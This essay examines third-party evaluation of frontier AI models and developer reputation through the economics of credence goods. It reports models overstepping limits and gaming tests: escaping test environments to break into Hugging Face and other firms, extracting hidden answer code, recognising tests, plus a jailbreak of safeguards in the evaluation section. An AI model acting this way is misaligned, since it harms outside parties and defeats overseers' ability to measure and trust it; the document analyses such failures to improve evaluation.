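# Third-party evaluation of frontier AI and the reputation of its developers

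## What outsiders can and cannot see about a frontier model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write software, answer questions, analyse documents and increasingly carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. A few companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most people who buy these models, build products on them, insure those products or write rules for them cannot see how the companies work or inspect a model's internals. They rely instead on third-party evaluation and the maker's reputation. In third-party evaluation, an organisation other than the maker tests a model or reviews the maker's practices. The maker's reputation is what outsiders believe about its systems and conduct, based on its past record and public image.

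The terms in this field are still settling. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the fullest set of definitions. More than forty people signed the paper, which proposes outside audits, and several of them work for organisations that already do this kind of work and would gain from more of it. The paper counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore lose its frontier status without changing, because the best models improve. The paper defines a developer as a company that trains a frontier model from scratch or greatly extends what one can do, for instance through further training. This excludes firms that only put someone else's model into their own products.

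Most leading developers do not release a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. They sell access through an app or a programming interface, so outsiders can send requests and read the responses. At release, the developer usually also publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers may give few details of how they reached their results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Brundage and colleagues complain that outsiders often cannot learn the exact conditions of a test, whether its result holds under other conditions, or whether someone softened or withheld an unfavourable finding.

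They also expect the hidden part to grow. A developer may run its most dangerous systems only inside the company, or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers. Testing the public product doesn't reveal much about those systems. Some of the secrecy is justified, because a precise account of how a safeguard fails is useful to anyone who wants to break it. Publishing everything is therefore not a solution, and much of the argument over outside evaluation is about who should have access to material that is too risky to make public.

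### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but the differences affect how much to trust a result. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a model, or the organisation that runs it. Verification is narrower and means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit systematically checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, and a frontier AI audit, as they define it, draws on non-public information.

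Suppose a developer states that its model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with a cyberattack. An outside evaluator could write its own set of such requests and publish the refusal rate. To verify the developer's claim, someone would have to obtain the developer's own test and run it again or inspect the records. An auditor would also ask whether customers get the same version of the model that the developer tested, whether the company followed its own policy in accepting 99 per cent as good enough, and who had the power to delay the release. Answering these questions requires internal documents and conversations with staff. Audits vary a good deal in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to mark how much an auditor has taken on trust.

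In September 2026, executives of six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Under the definitions above, auditing and evaluation differ greatly in depth.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written by staff at the UK AI Security Institute when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, describes independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. The staff judged the science too young to give confident assurance that a particular system is safe. They still thought the work worth doing, partly because outsiders can check companies' claims and partly because developers can fix the problems testers find. Brundage and colleagues report cases in which developers fixed problems that the UK institute and its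 American counterpart had found in models before release.

### The outside evaluators

The organisations that do this work differ in who pays for them and in what they look at. The best-known are these:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that lives mainly on donations, studies what AI agents can do and whether developers are on track to lose control of them.
- Transluce, also a nonprofit, does research on AI systems and builds tools for examining their behaviour.
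- SecureBio, a third nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developer did not intend. It worked as a nonprofit until January 2026, when Apollo Research (2026) announced its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission, and took money from investors.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models for dangerous capabilities and tries to get past their safeguards.
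- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work for the US government from within NIST, the federal standards agency. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agency announced testing before release for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- Epoch AI, a research institute, runs benchmarks, including a set of very hard mathematics problems, and tracks trends across models.
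- The ARC Prize Foundation maintains puzzles and games that test whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules.
- Artificial Analysis, a company, compares models on quality, speed and price.
- Vals AI, another company, tests models on professional tasks such as legal and financial work.
- Irregular, a security firm, tests models' hacking skills and their resistance to attack.

Consultancies have also begun to enter the field. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture staff would work inside the company as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's.

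A buyer choosing a model for office work will find a price and quality comparison from Artificial Analysis much more useful than a study of whether a model would deceive its developer. A regulator may need the study more. How much an outside test adds depends on what its reader could have found out alone, and economists have a way of classifying what people can find out for themselves.

### Search, experience and credence qualities

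The economist Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities from experience qualities in a 1970 article, *Information and Consumer Behavior*. His *Advertising as Information* (1974) defines a search quality as one that a buyer can determine by inspection before purchase, such as the style of a dress, and an experience quality as one that the buyer cannot determine before purchase, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added the credence quality, which a buyer cannot judge even after using the product.

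Their standard example is repair work, such as the car repairs in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006). A driver whose car runs again knows that the fault is gone, but not whether the car needed a new part or only an adjustment. Unless she asks to see the old part, she may not know whether the mechanic replaced anything. The paper also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Those groups may differ in more than knowledge, but the gap is what one would expect if some surgeons sell operations to patients who cannot judge whether they need them.

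A customer at a garage does not know what repairs she needs. The problem is simpler with food, where a shopper knows that she wants eggs from well-kept hens but cannot tell by eating them whether she got them. An AI customer's position is closer to the egg shopper's. Nearly every customer wants a model that will not cause serious harm, but ordinary use gives her little means of checking. Unlike the mechanic and the farmer, who know what they sold, a developer may not fully know how its own model behaves.

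### Where a model's qualities fall

Price is mostly a search quality, meaning that buyers can compare it before they buy. Developers publish a price per token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The cost of a finished job is harder to know in advance because models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so buyers learn it by trying the models.

Coding skill is an experience quality that users can judge quickly, because they can see whether a program runs. Suppose one model completes 75 per cent of a firm's typical programming tasks and another completes 60 per cent. If the firm gives each model a hundred tasks, the better one has about a 99 per cent chance of completing more of them. A busy team gets through that many tasks in days. But a program can pass its tests and still contain a security hole that nobody notices until an intruder finds it, so the ability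 to write secure code behaves like a credence quality.

Whether users can judge a model's factual reliability depends on what they already know. A tax lawyer who asks about tax law will notice wrong answers and form a fair opinion of the model within a week or two. Someone who asks about a symptom because he has no doctor to consult may never learn that the answer was wrong, or may blame something else when he gets worse. For him the model's reliability is a credence quality, meaning he cannot judge it even after using the model, much as he could not have judged a doctor's.

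Resistance to misuse is harder still for a customer to observe. An honest customer never asks the model for help building a weapon or breaking into a network, so she doesn't see how it responds to people who do. She may notice that it refuses some innocent requests, but a model that does this can still comply with a skilled attacker's requests. Weak safeguards also tend to harm people other than the customer, so even a customer who could test them has limited reason to pay for it.

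That leaves behaviour in rare, high-stakes cases, where the arithmetic is against the customer. Suppose that a model does something seriously harmful once in a million runs, for example wiping a company's records while tidying a disk, and suppose that the runs are independent of each other. The chance that a customer sees no failure in *n* runs is

(1 − 0.000001)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000).

If a model fails once in a million runs, a customer who runs it ten thousand times has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failures. A customer would need about three million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one. Ten thousand clean runs rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above roughly three in ten thousand, which is three hundred times the true rate. If a second model were ten times as dangerous, about nine in ten customers would still see no failures in ten thousand runs,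 and they would have no reason to think worse of it than of the safer model.

If the developer's customers together make a hundred million runs a day, about a hundred still end badly, and the people affected mostly don't know one another. The developer may be able to search its records of all the runs, while each customer has only her own. Real failures also cluster in particular circumstances, so a customer whose work never involves those circumstances learns even less than the formula suggests. An outside tester can seek out those circumstances instead of waiting for them to arise. But Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about other settings. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them.

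In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who are campaigning for a bill that would set up licensed outside verifiers, argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to report them. This is a little too strong for the OpenAI case, because by their own account Hugging Face's security staff had noticed suspicious activity. The Anthropic case supports their argument better, because nobody, including Anthropic, detected those break-ins when they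 happened. Customers who used Anthropic's models every working day in the meantime could not have learned of the break-ins from that use.

### What a developer's name stands for

A developer's reputation can come from its record, as when programmers who have used several of its models compare notes and expect the next one to be good because the earlier ones were. It can also come from brand image, the impression a company creates through its advertising, its executives' public statements and its general look. Outsiders seldom distinguish the two, but a bad product damages a record as soon as customers notice the problem, while an image can survive until then.

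Nelson's analysis of advertising helps show where a developer's image can differ most from the facts. He observes that the maker of a stomach remedy has an incentive to call it the most soothing on the market even if it is the least soothing, so the claim carries no information. A seller who expects to be believed has reason to be honest if either belief in the claim adds nothing to profit from first-time buyers or the seller can make the claim true at no cost. A developer's claim that its model resists misuse meets neither condition. The claim helps win cautious first-time customers such as banks and hospitals, and good safeguards require staff and testing time and reduce sales when the model refuses legitimate work.

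Nelson thought that heavy advertising is a sign of quality, whatever its wording, because a company gains most from a memorable name when buyers like the product enough to come back. That reasoning may well hold for coding skill. It applies little to safety, since a customer who comes back has learned that the model is useful but almost nothing about whether it would have helped a criminal. A developer that presents itself as careful may be careful, but the customer's own experience doesn't help her tell.

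A developer therefore has at least two reputations. Its capability reputation is what outsiders believe about what its systems can do, and its safety reputation is what they believe about how unlikely those systems are to cause serious harm, given their safeguards and the company's practices. In management research, *The path dependence of organizational reputation* (Mishina, Block and Mannor, 2012) similarly separates judgments of an organisation's capabilities from judgments of its character. Capability judgments are how outsiders rate a firm's quality and performance. Character judgments are "collective judgments regarding a firm's incentives and behavioural tendencies", in the wording that *When a Sinner Does a Good Deed* adopts from that paper.

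A developer's reputation for safety resembles its reputation for character, but only loosely. A developer with the best intentions can release a dangerous model because it lacks the skill to find the danger, so judging safety requires assessing competence as well as motive. Anthropic's disclosure bears on both. The company looked for trouble in its own records and published what it found, which reflects well on its conduct, but it had also failed for months to notice that its models were breaking into other firms.

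A developer's reputation for building good software gives customers some reason to think its software is also safe, because both take able engineers. But a model that is better at programming is, other things equal, also better at writing an attack, so it can do more harm if its safeguards fail. Mishina and colleagues also treat reputation as specific to each group of people who deal with a firm. A programmer and an insurer can hold different views of the same developer without either being mistaken, because the programmer has watched the model work and the insurer has to price events that few people have seen. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related harm from their policies altogether.

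## How the fear of losing a reputation keeps quality up, and when it does not

A customer who cannot judge a model's safety even after using it has to trust the seller. Since the 1970s, economists have studied why a seller would deserve that trust. Broadly, they have found that a seller keeps quality up when it expects to lose more from exposure than it can save by lowering quality. This expected loss depends on the seller's future profits and on the chance of exposure, which can be very low when the flaw is in a model's safety.

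### A market in which nobody has a name

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that trade can stop entirely when buyers cannot tell good products from bad and have no sellers' names to go by. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values his car at its quality, and a buyer would value the same car at 1.5 times its quality, so both would gain from a sale. But buyers see only the price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less are willing to sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1 for it. A lower price doesn't help, because the owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them and the average falls again. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three quarters of that price to a buyer, so no sales take place.

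Akerlof counted this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose. He also observed that when buyers judge goods by their average quality, the rewards for good quality go mainly to sellers as a group, so each seller has little reason to supply it.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to AI companies. It argues that a firm that pays for safety teams and testing cannot charge extra for them, because its competitors use the same marketing language and buyers discount all such claims equally. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to be more successful financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The paper argues for independent certification, and its diagnosis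 suits that remedy. The survey shows that investors doubt their own judgment, but it does not show that safety earns nothing.

Buyers can see much of what a model can do, so the frontier AI market hasn't collapsed like Akerlof's used-car market. If his argument applies, it applies to safety, which buyers can't see. Companies can sell many capable models and still spend too little on safety. Akerlof's car owners also sell once and disappear, whereas a developer keeps selling under its own name and could lose future sales if its reputation suffers.

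### Paying the seller to stay honest

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when repeat business alone can hold a seller to its promises. Their model leaves out courts and assumes that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers know who made each product and share information freely, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period.

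Under perfect competition, the threat of losing customers is not enough to keep quality up. The price only just covers the cost of good quality, so a firm earns nothing above its costs and loses nothing when its customers leave. It makes more money by charging that price once and delivering the minimum quality. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the minimum, so good products disappear even though everyone would learn of any cheating at once.

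Buyers can give a firm a reason to maintain quality by paying a price above cost, because the firm loses that extra profit in future periods if it cheats. Klein and Leffler liken this premium to "protection money". A higher price also makes cheating more profitable, but only for one period, whereas an honest firm earns the premium in every period. Under most cost conditions, a high enough premium will therefore keep the firm honest.

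Profits like these attract competitors, who would normally push the price down, but buyers here take a lower price as a sign that the seller has too little to lose. Firms instead compete by spending on things that would become worthless if they lost their reputation, such as a logo, an expensive sign or an advertising campaign, and this spending works like collateral. Nelson had argued that heavy advertising signals a product that buyers will want again, while Klein and Leffler argue that it shows how much the seller would lose by cheating. By this reasoning, a developer's computer chips are weak collateral because it could sell them to other companies. A model it has trained is better collateral if customers would stop using it once they distrusted the company.

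Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, also found that good products must sell for more than they cost to make. In his account, the premium also repays the seller for building a reputation. A newcomer has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until buyers learn that they are good, and the later profits make up for that early loss.

Shapiro also looked at minimum quality standards. A legal minimum limits how far a seller can cut quality, which reduces the gain from cheating, so a smaller premium is enough to prevent it. The drawback is that the standard removes cheaper products that some buyers would have preferred.

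### The honesty condition

The core of these models fits in one line. Take a seller that buyers trust, and let

- *m* be its margin per period, meaning its revenue less the cost of proper quality;
- *s* be what it saves in one period by cutting quality;
- *d* be the probability that outsiders find out about the cut;
- *δ* be the discount factor, or what one unit of profit in the next period is worth to the seller today.

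Suppose that customers who find out never come back. The margins that the seller stands to lose, counted from the next period onwards, are worth

δm + δ²m + δ³m + … = δm/(1 − δ).

Cutting quality brings in *s* for certain and loses that sum with probability *d*. Honesty therefore pays if

**s ≤ δ·d·m/(1 − δ).**

A seller might instead plan to cut quality in every period until someone notices. That plan is worth (m + s)/(1 − δ(1 − d)), while staying honest is worth m/(1 − δ). Comparing the two gives the same condition.

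*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an earlier version of Shapiro's article, derives this condition for the case where discovery is certain (*d* = 1), using an interest rate instead of a discount factor. Shapiro then allows for the chance that buyers fail to observe the true quality, and the premium rises in proportion to 1/*d*. He gives a product's safety features as an example of something hard to detect even after purchase.

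If *m* is 1 and *δ* is 0.9, the largest saving the seller will pass up is 9*d*. The table gives this limit for three illustrative values of *d*, and the smallest margin that would stop the seller from cutting quality if doing so saved it 1 per period.

| Situation | *d* | Largest saving passed up (*m* = 1) | Smallest margin needed (*s* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible capability, ordinary use | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.14 |
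| Rare safety failure, ordinary use | 0.01 | 0.09 | 11.1 |
| Safety, with outside testing | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.37 |

A developer in the first row would lose by selling a model that writes worse code than promised, even if that saved several periods' profit. The same developer, with the same customers and margin, would gain by dropping a safeguard that costs a tenth of its margin, because 0.1 is more than 0.09. It need not be any less honest in the second case, since the rows differ only in the chance that somebody notices.

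Outside testing that raises *d* from 0.01 to 0.3 raises the limit thirtyfold. The tester in this example cannot fine anyone or block a release. The penalty is still the loss of customers, which testing makes likely enough to matter. If the developer had no future profits to protect, *m* would be zero, and so would the limit, whatever the value of *d*.

So testing can strengthen reputation, but it can also partly replace it. A buyer who can look up a reliable result for each model relies less on the maker's reputation, and an unknown company with the same result can compete for her business. Shapiro found that better information lowers both the premium for quality and the value of an established reputation. This is because a seller that testers watch closely needs a much smaller margin to stay honest, as the last column of the table shows.

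The margin in the condition is everything the developer earns from the customers it would lose, including what they pay for capability. This weakens the argument that Papakonstantinou and colleagues draw from Akerlof. A developer that can't charge extra for safety still has a reason to keep its models safe if customers would stop buying a capable but dangerous one.

### When the evidence is noisy

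The condition assumes that outsiders never accuse an honest seller by mistake. Suppose instead that a faulty test or an unlucky incident destroys an honest developer's reputation with probability *f* in each period. The honest developer's business is then worth less, and good conduct protects it less well. The limit becomes

δ(d − f)·m/(1 − δ(1 − f)).

With *d* at 0.3, a false-alarm rate *f* of 0.05 cuts the incentive that testing creates from 2.7 to about 1.6, a loss of about two fifths. An evaluator who wants developers to take more care therefore has to avoid wrong accusations as well as missed failures.

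Luck also causes a problem over time. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) studies a long-lived player, such as a firm, that may be committed to high quality whatever the cost or may be an ordinary profit-seeker imitating a committed firm. Only the firm knows which it is. The people it deals with each do so only briefly, and they all see the same imperfect evidence of its conduct. The paper proves that the imitator cannot keep its reputation for ever if the conduct it imitates isn't credible, which means roughly that the firm would not keep up that conduct if everyone knew it was a profit-seeker.

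Intuitively, buyers blame luck when a well-regarded firm produces a bad result, so a lapse does the firm little harm and it has reason to lapse. But lapses make bad results more frequent, and with a long enough record buyers can tell whether a firm is reliable or only imitating one that is.

A reputation is most exposed to this process when the honesty condition fails. If the condition holds, even a known profit-seeker has reason to behave well, and its reputation can last. If *d* is 0.01 and a safeguard costs more than 0.09, the developer should eventually lose its reputation for safety, though the theorem gives no timescale. If a failure happens once in a million runs, the company might cease to exist before buyers learn that its reputation was undeserved.

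Whether reputation keeps quality up also depends on the kind of news buyers get. *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) assumes that quality lasts for a while and depends on a firm's past investment, and defines reputation as the market's belief about that quality. It compares markets where buyers learn from successes with markets where they learn from failures.

When reputation depends on good news, such as a breakthrough that only a high-quality firm could produce, a firm's incentive to invest falls as its reputation rises. One more success adds little to the reputation of a firm that is already admired, but a lot to that of a firm with a poor name. When reputation depends on bad news, the incentive rises with reputation, as Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2010) explained in an earlier version, because a respected firm has far more to lose from a breakdown than a firm that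 nobody trusts, which has hardly any reputation left to lose.

People tend to learn about a model's capability from good news, such as its solving a problem that earlier models could not, but they learn about safety mostly from bad news. If the theory carries over, a developer with a strong reputation for safety has the most reason to protect it, and a developer known for carelessness has the least reason to reform. Evaluators could give careless developers more reason to improve by reporting good results as well as failures. A developer whose safety everyone already takes for granted would gain little from passing another evaluation, so the threat of bad news would still matter more to it.

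In the simplest cases of the 2013 model, news immediately reveals a firm's quality. An AI incident seldom does, because a careful developer can have one and a careless developer can go years without one. The developer may not know how safe its own model is either. *A Reputational Theory of Firm Dynamics* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2022) allows for this by separating the market's belief about a firm's quality from the firm's own belief. Buyers in this model learn from public breakthroughs, and a firm that goes too long without one loses revenue and eventually closes. Its investment rises for a time after its last breakthrough, then falls as it nears closure.

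Klein and Leffler describe the extreme case, in which buyers and seller both know which period will be the firm's last. No premium can keep the firm honest in that period, because it has no later sales to lose. Since buyers expect it to cheat then, the firm has no future premium to protect in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first period. The argument fails if nobody knows which period will be the last. A struggling developer rarely knows exactly when it will close, but the sooner it expects to, the less reason it has to protect its reputation.

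### Where frontier AI departs from the models

Klein and Leffler assume that what buyers know about a firm never goes out of date. But frontier developers keep replacing their models, and experience with an old model is only partial evidence about the next. The company's staff and procedures carry over, but those change as well. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that Meta has disbanded its Responsible AI team, that Microsoft has eliminated its Ethics & Society division and that OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety work. Such changes are also hard to reconcile with the assumption of Cripps and colleagues that a firm's type is fixed, since a company that really was committed to safety can stop being so.

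Rapid change also affects how much future profit a developer has to lose. Suppose each period brings a 20 per cent chance that a rival's better model takes all of a developer's customers, however well the developer has behaved. The effective discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.72, and the limit drops from 9*d* to about 2.6*d*. Growth has the opposite effect, and Klein and Leffler note that a growing firm needs a smaller premium to stay honest. With margins growing at 5 per cent per period and no such rival, the limit would be about 17*d*. A leading developer in a growing market may therefore have much more to lose than one that is falling behind.

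The fear of losing a reputation can be too weak to prevent catastrophic failures, because the most a seller can lose in these models is its own future business, which is worth 9 in the worked example. Suppose dropping a safeguard saves the developer 1 but creates a one-in-a-hundred chance of a disaster that everyone notices and that does 900 worth of damage. The expected damage is 9, but the developer's expected loss is only 0.09, so it gains by dropping the safeguard. Here, too, people discover the poor quality only by suffering the disaster. A tester who finds the weakness beforehand raises *d* without anyone getting hurt.

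Lawsuits could add to the penalty, but a company cannot pay out more than it has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages it would owe. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) treats this as one reason why frontier developers may take too little care over extreme risks. Trout, who works for a start-up that sells AI insurance, proposes making insurance compulsory for such risks.

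Trout also separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt other people. Customers have a reason to pay for protection against accidents that would hurt them. The market does much less to discourage accidents that hurt others, as with pollution from a factory, so legal liability has to do more. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models partly resembled this example.

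If only a tenth of a developer's business would leave over harm to strangers, the limit falls to a tenth of what it would otherwise be. Even with outside testing at *d* = 0.3, it would be 0.27, and it would be lower still if customers had no good alternative. But harm to strangers may also lead regulators to tighten the rules, insurers to refuse cover or staff to resign, any of which can be expensive for the developer.

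### When one developer's failure hurts them all

Outsiders may judge the AI industry as a whole as well as each developer separately. In a 1996 article, *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, the economist Jean Tirole analysed groups whose members' individual records are hard to see, so outsiders judge members partly by what they know about the group. Each member then gains less from behaving well, because others share the credit. A bad reputation can also last after the members who caused it have left, because newcomers who expect to be distrusted have less reason to behave well.

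Suppose that five equal developers share one reputation because buyers who discover a failure cannot tell which company was responsible, and so blame all five equally. The developer at fault bears a fifth of the loss, so its limit falls from 9*d* to 1.8*d*. Klein and Leffler excluded this case by assuming that buyers can identify the company responsible. That assumption suits frontier AI fairly well, because customers usually know whose model they are using.

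A shared reputation can also do damage when everybody knows who is to blame. If a disaster at one developer turned the public against AI, all five could lose their future business. The careless developer would weigh only its own loss of 9, although the industry would lose 45. Careful developers would be worse off even before a disaster, because a rival's mistake could wipe out the future business they are protecting. If each of the other four had a 1 per cent chance per period of causing such a disaster, a careful developer's own limit would fall from 9*d* to about 6.4*d*.

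Trout argues that a shared reputation can make developers less careful in both ordinary and extreme cases, but doubts that the market failure is large in ordinary ones. Users can find public tests of how often consumer products make things up, and reviewers report on unreliable code. Business customers find it harder to foresee what a widely deployed system will do, but insurers and AI vendors have begun to offer cover and guarantees, which help buyers tell better products from worse ones. Because there is both supply and demand for such protection, Trout finds it much harder to argue that there is a significant market failure for small and medium-sized accidents to customers. Trout works in AI insurance and may be inclined to think well of this market, but concedes that it is too early to know how it will affect developers' care.

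Trout expects developers to take much less care to prevent rare disasters than would be efficient. No AI accident on that scale had happened when Trout wrote, so Trout argues from other industries, especially nuclear power. The accidents at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011 set off public and regulatory reactions that damaged the whole nuclear industry in each country. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years.

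After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police one another. It inspects plants and grades their operators. It works mostly through peer pressure, but an operator has to belong to it to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, and its inspections affect what the insurer charges. Federal regulators back it with the power to revoke licences. Trout regards it as unusually effective self-regulation. However, operators set it up only after the accident, and they already had liability insurance when the accident happened.

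A shared reputation also gave nuclear plant operators a reason to keep problems quiet. When the owner of the Three Mile Island plant sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement to avoid further embarrassment, and the case ended abruptly. Concern for a shared reputation may therefore lead an industry to raise its standards while making it harder for outsiders to learn what went wrong.

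AI developers have begun to cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Trout considers very far from equivalent to the nuclear institute. There are also signs that one company's failure can make another more careful. For example, Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Concern for the industry's reputation may have played a part, but fear for its own reputation would have given Anthropic the same reason to look.

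## How a third-party evaluation is made and what it can show

An outside test strengthens a developer's incentives only to the extent that its results are accurate. An evaluator makes many choices between the first question and the published report, and a mistake in any of them can make a model look better or worse than it is.

### Choosing what to test

An evaluator first has to decide which claim to test and whose methods to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions outsiders can serve: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum's members are developers, and the document describes practices they use or have considered, not requirements.

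Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The outsider may rerun the developer's tests, review their design, or trace the argument from the results to the decision to release. Rerunning a test can catch mistakes in how the developer ran it, but won't reveal that the test measures the wrong thing. A design review can catch that problem, but misses errors that appear only when the test is run. For robustness, outsiders use their own methods, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They can find problems the developer didn't think to look for, but the Forum warns that their methods vary in quality and that few people have both testing skill and deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Supplementation means providing expertise the developer lacks, for example by designing a biosecurity test for internal use. This may improve the developer's work, but it gives the public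 little independent evidence.

Confirmation is sometimes the only practical choice. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained them further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company instead asked outside assessors to review its methods. It changed some of the methods in response and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions.

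The most common problem at this stage is measuring a proxy for what matters. A quiz about pathogens, for example, may measure general knowledge of microbiology. A high score then overstates the danger if lack of knowledge was never what stopped people from making a weapon. A test can also be so hard that every model fails it, and so give no warning as the danger grows.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its view of good practice, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. The playbook distinguishes claims about the most a model can do, claims about how well safeguards resist attack, and claims about which of several models is better. A fair comparison needs the same conditions for every model, while an estimate of the most a model can do needs whatever conditions suit that model best. Readers who treat a comparison score as an upper limit will therefore tend to underrate the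 models.

### Access and effort

Most outside evaluators have black-box access, meaning they send requests to a model and read its replies. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) compares this to doing biology without a microscope and describes three deeper kinds of access. Grey-box access shows some of a model's internals, such as the numerical values it computes as it runs. De facto white-box access lets an evaluator run any procedure on the model but not copy its weights, and white-box access is complete. Black-box access is enough to test whether a model can be persuaded to ignore its safeguards, but searching its internals for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave, requires at least grey-box access.

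The results also depend on which version of the model is tested. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a dangerous task it could have completed, so the test understates its capability. For this reason, OpenAI has given biology and cybersecurity testers versions with and without safeguards. Testers who receive an early version can also underestimate the final one if training continues after they finish.

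Evaluators then have to bring out what the model can do, which they call elicitation. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, tracks its work and lets it try again after a mistake. They also depend on the computing budget. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the higher budget. Such a result is a lower bound on what the model can do, and OpenAI counts avoidably weak elicitation as a failure of measurement.

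Testers who put in too little effort can make a model look less capable and its safeguards look stronger than they are. The institute's experts found a way past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every harmful hacking request OpenAI had supplied. They used a custom harness to repeat the attack throughout a long task, and simpler prompting might not have shown how far it could go. Testers with far more money than any likely attacker can instead exaggerate the risk. OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works twice in a hundred attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs about $2,500 on average, which may be cheap for a criminal despite the low success rate.

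### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

Even a well-chosen test can contain bad questions. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects, which OpenAI published in 2024 after engineers had screened them for faults. A model reads a description of a problem and writes a fix, which must pass hidden tests. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of those problems. Many of the hidden tests required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct fixes.

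That amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the full set, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362 in the same way. A model that solved everything except those 82 would score about 84 per cent. The best score at the time was 80.9 per cent, so the benchmark had little room left to show differences between the best models.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. It used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could recite details of some problems or of the original programmers' fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Because faulty tests lower a score and leaked answers raise it, readers can't tell from the final percentage which effect was larger.

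OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then had to withdraw the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with human supervision judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while a panel of software engineers put the number at 249. The top pass rate had climbed from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A score of 80.3 per cent means about 587 passes, but the lower count of broken tasks leaves 531 sound ones, so at least 56 of the passes must have come on broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which inflates scores. OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and has an interest in which ones people use, but in this case it discarded one it had built and another it had recommended.

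### Scoring a model that cheats

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same basic harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

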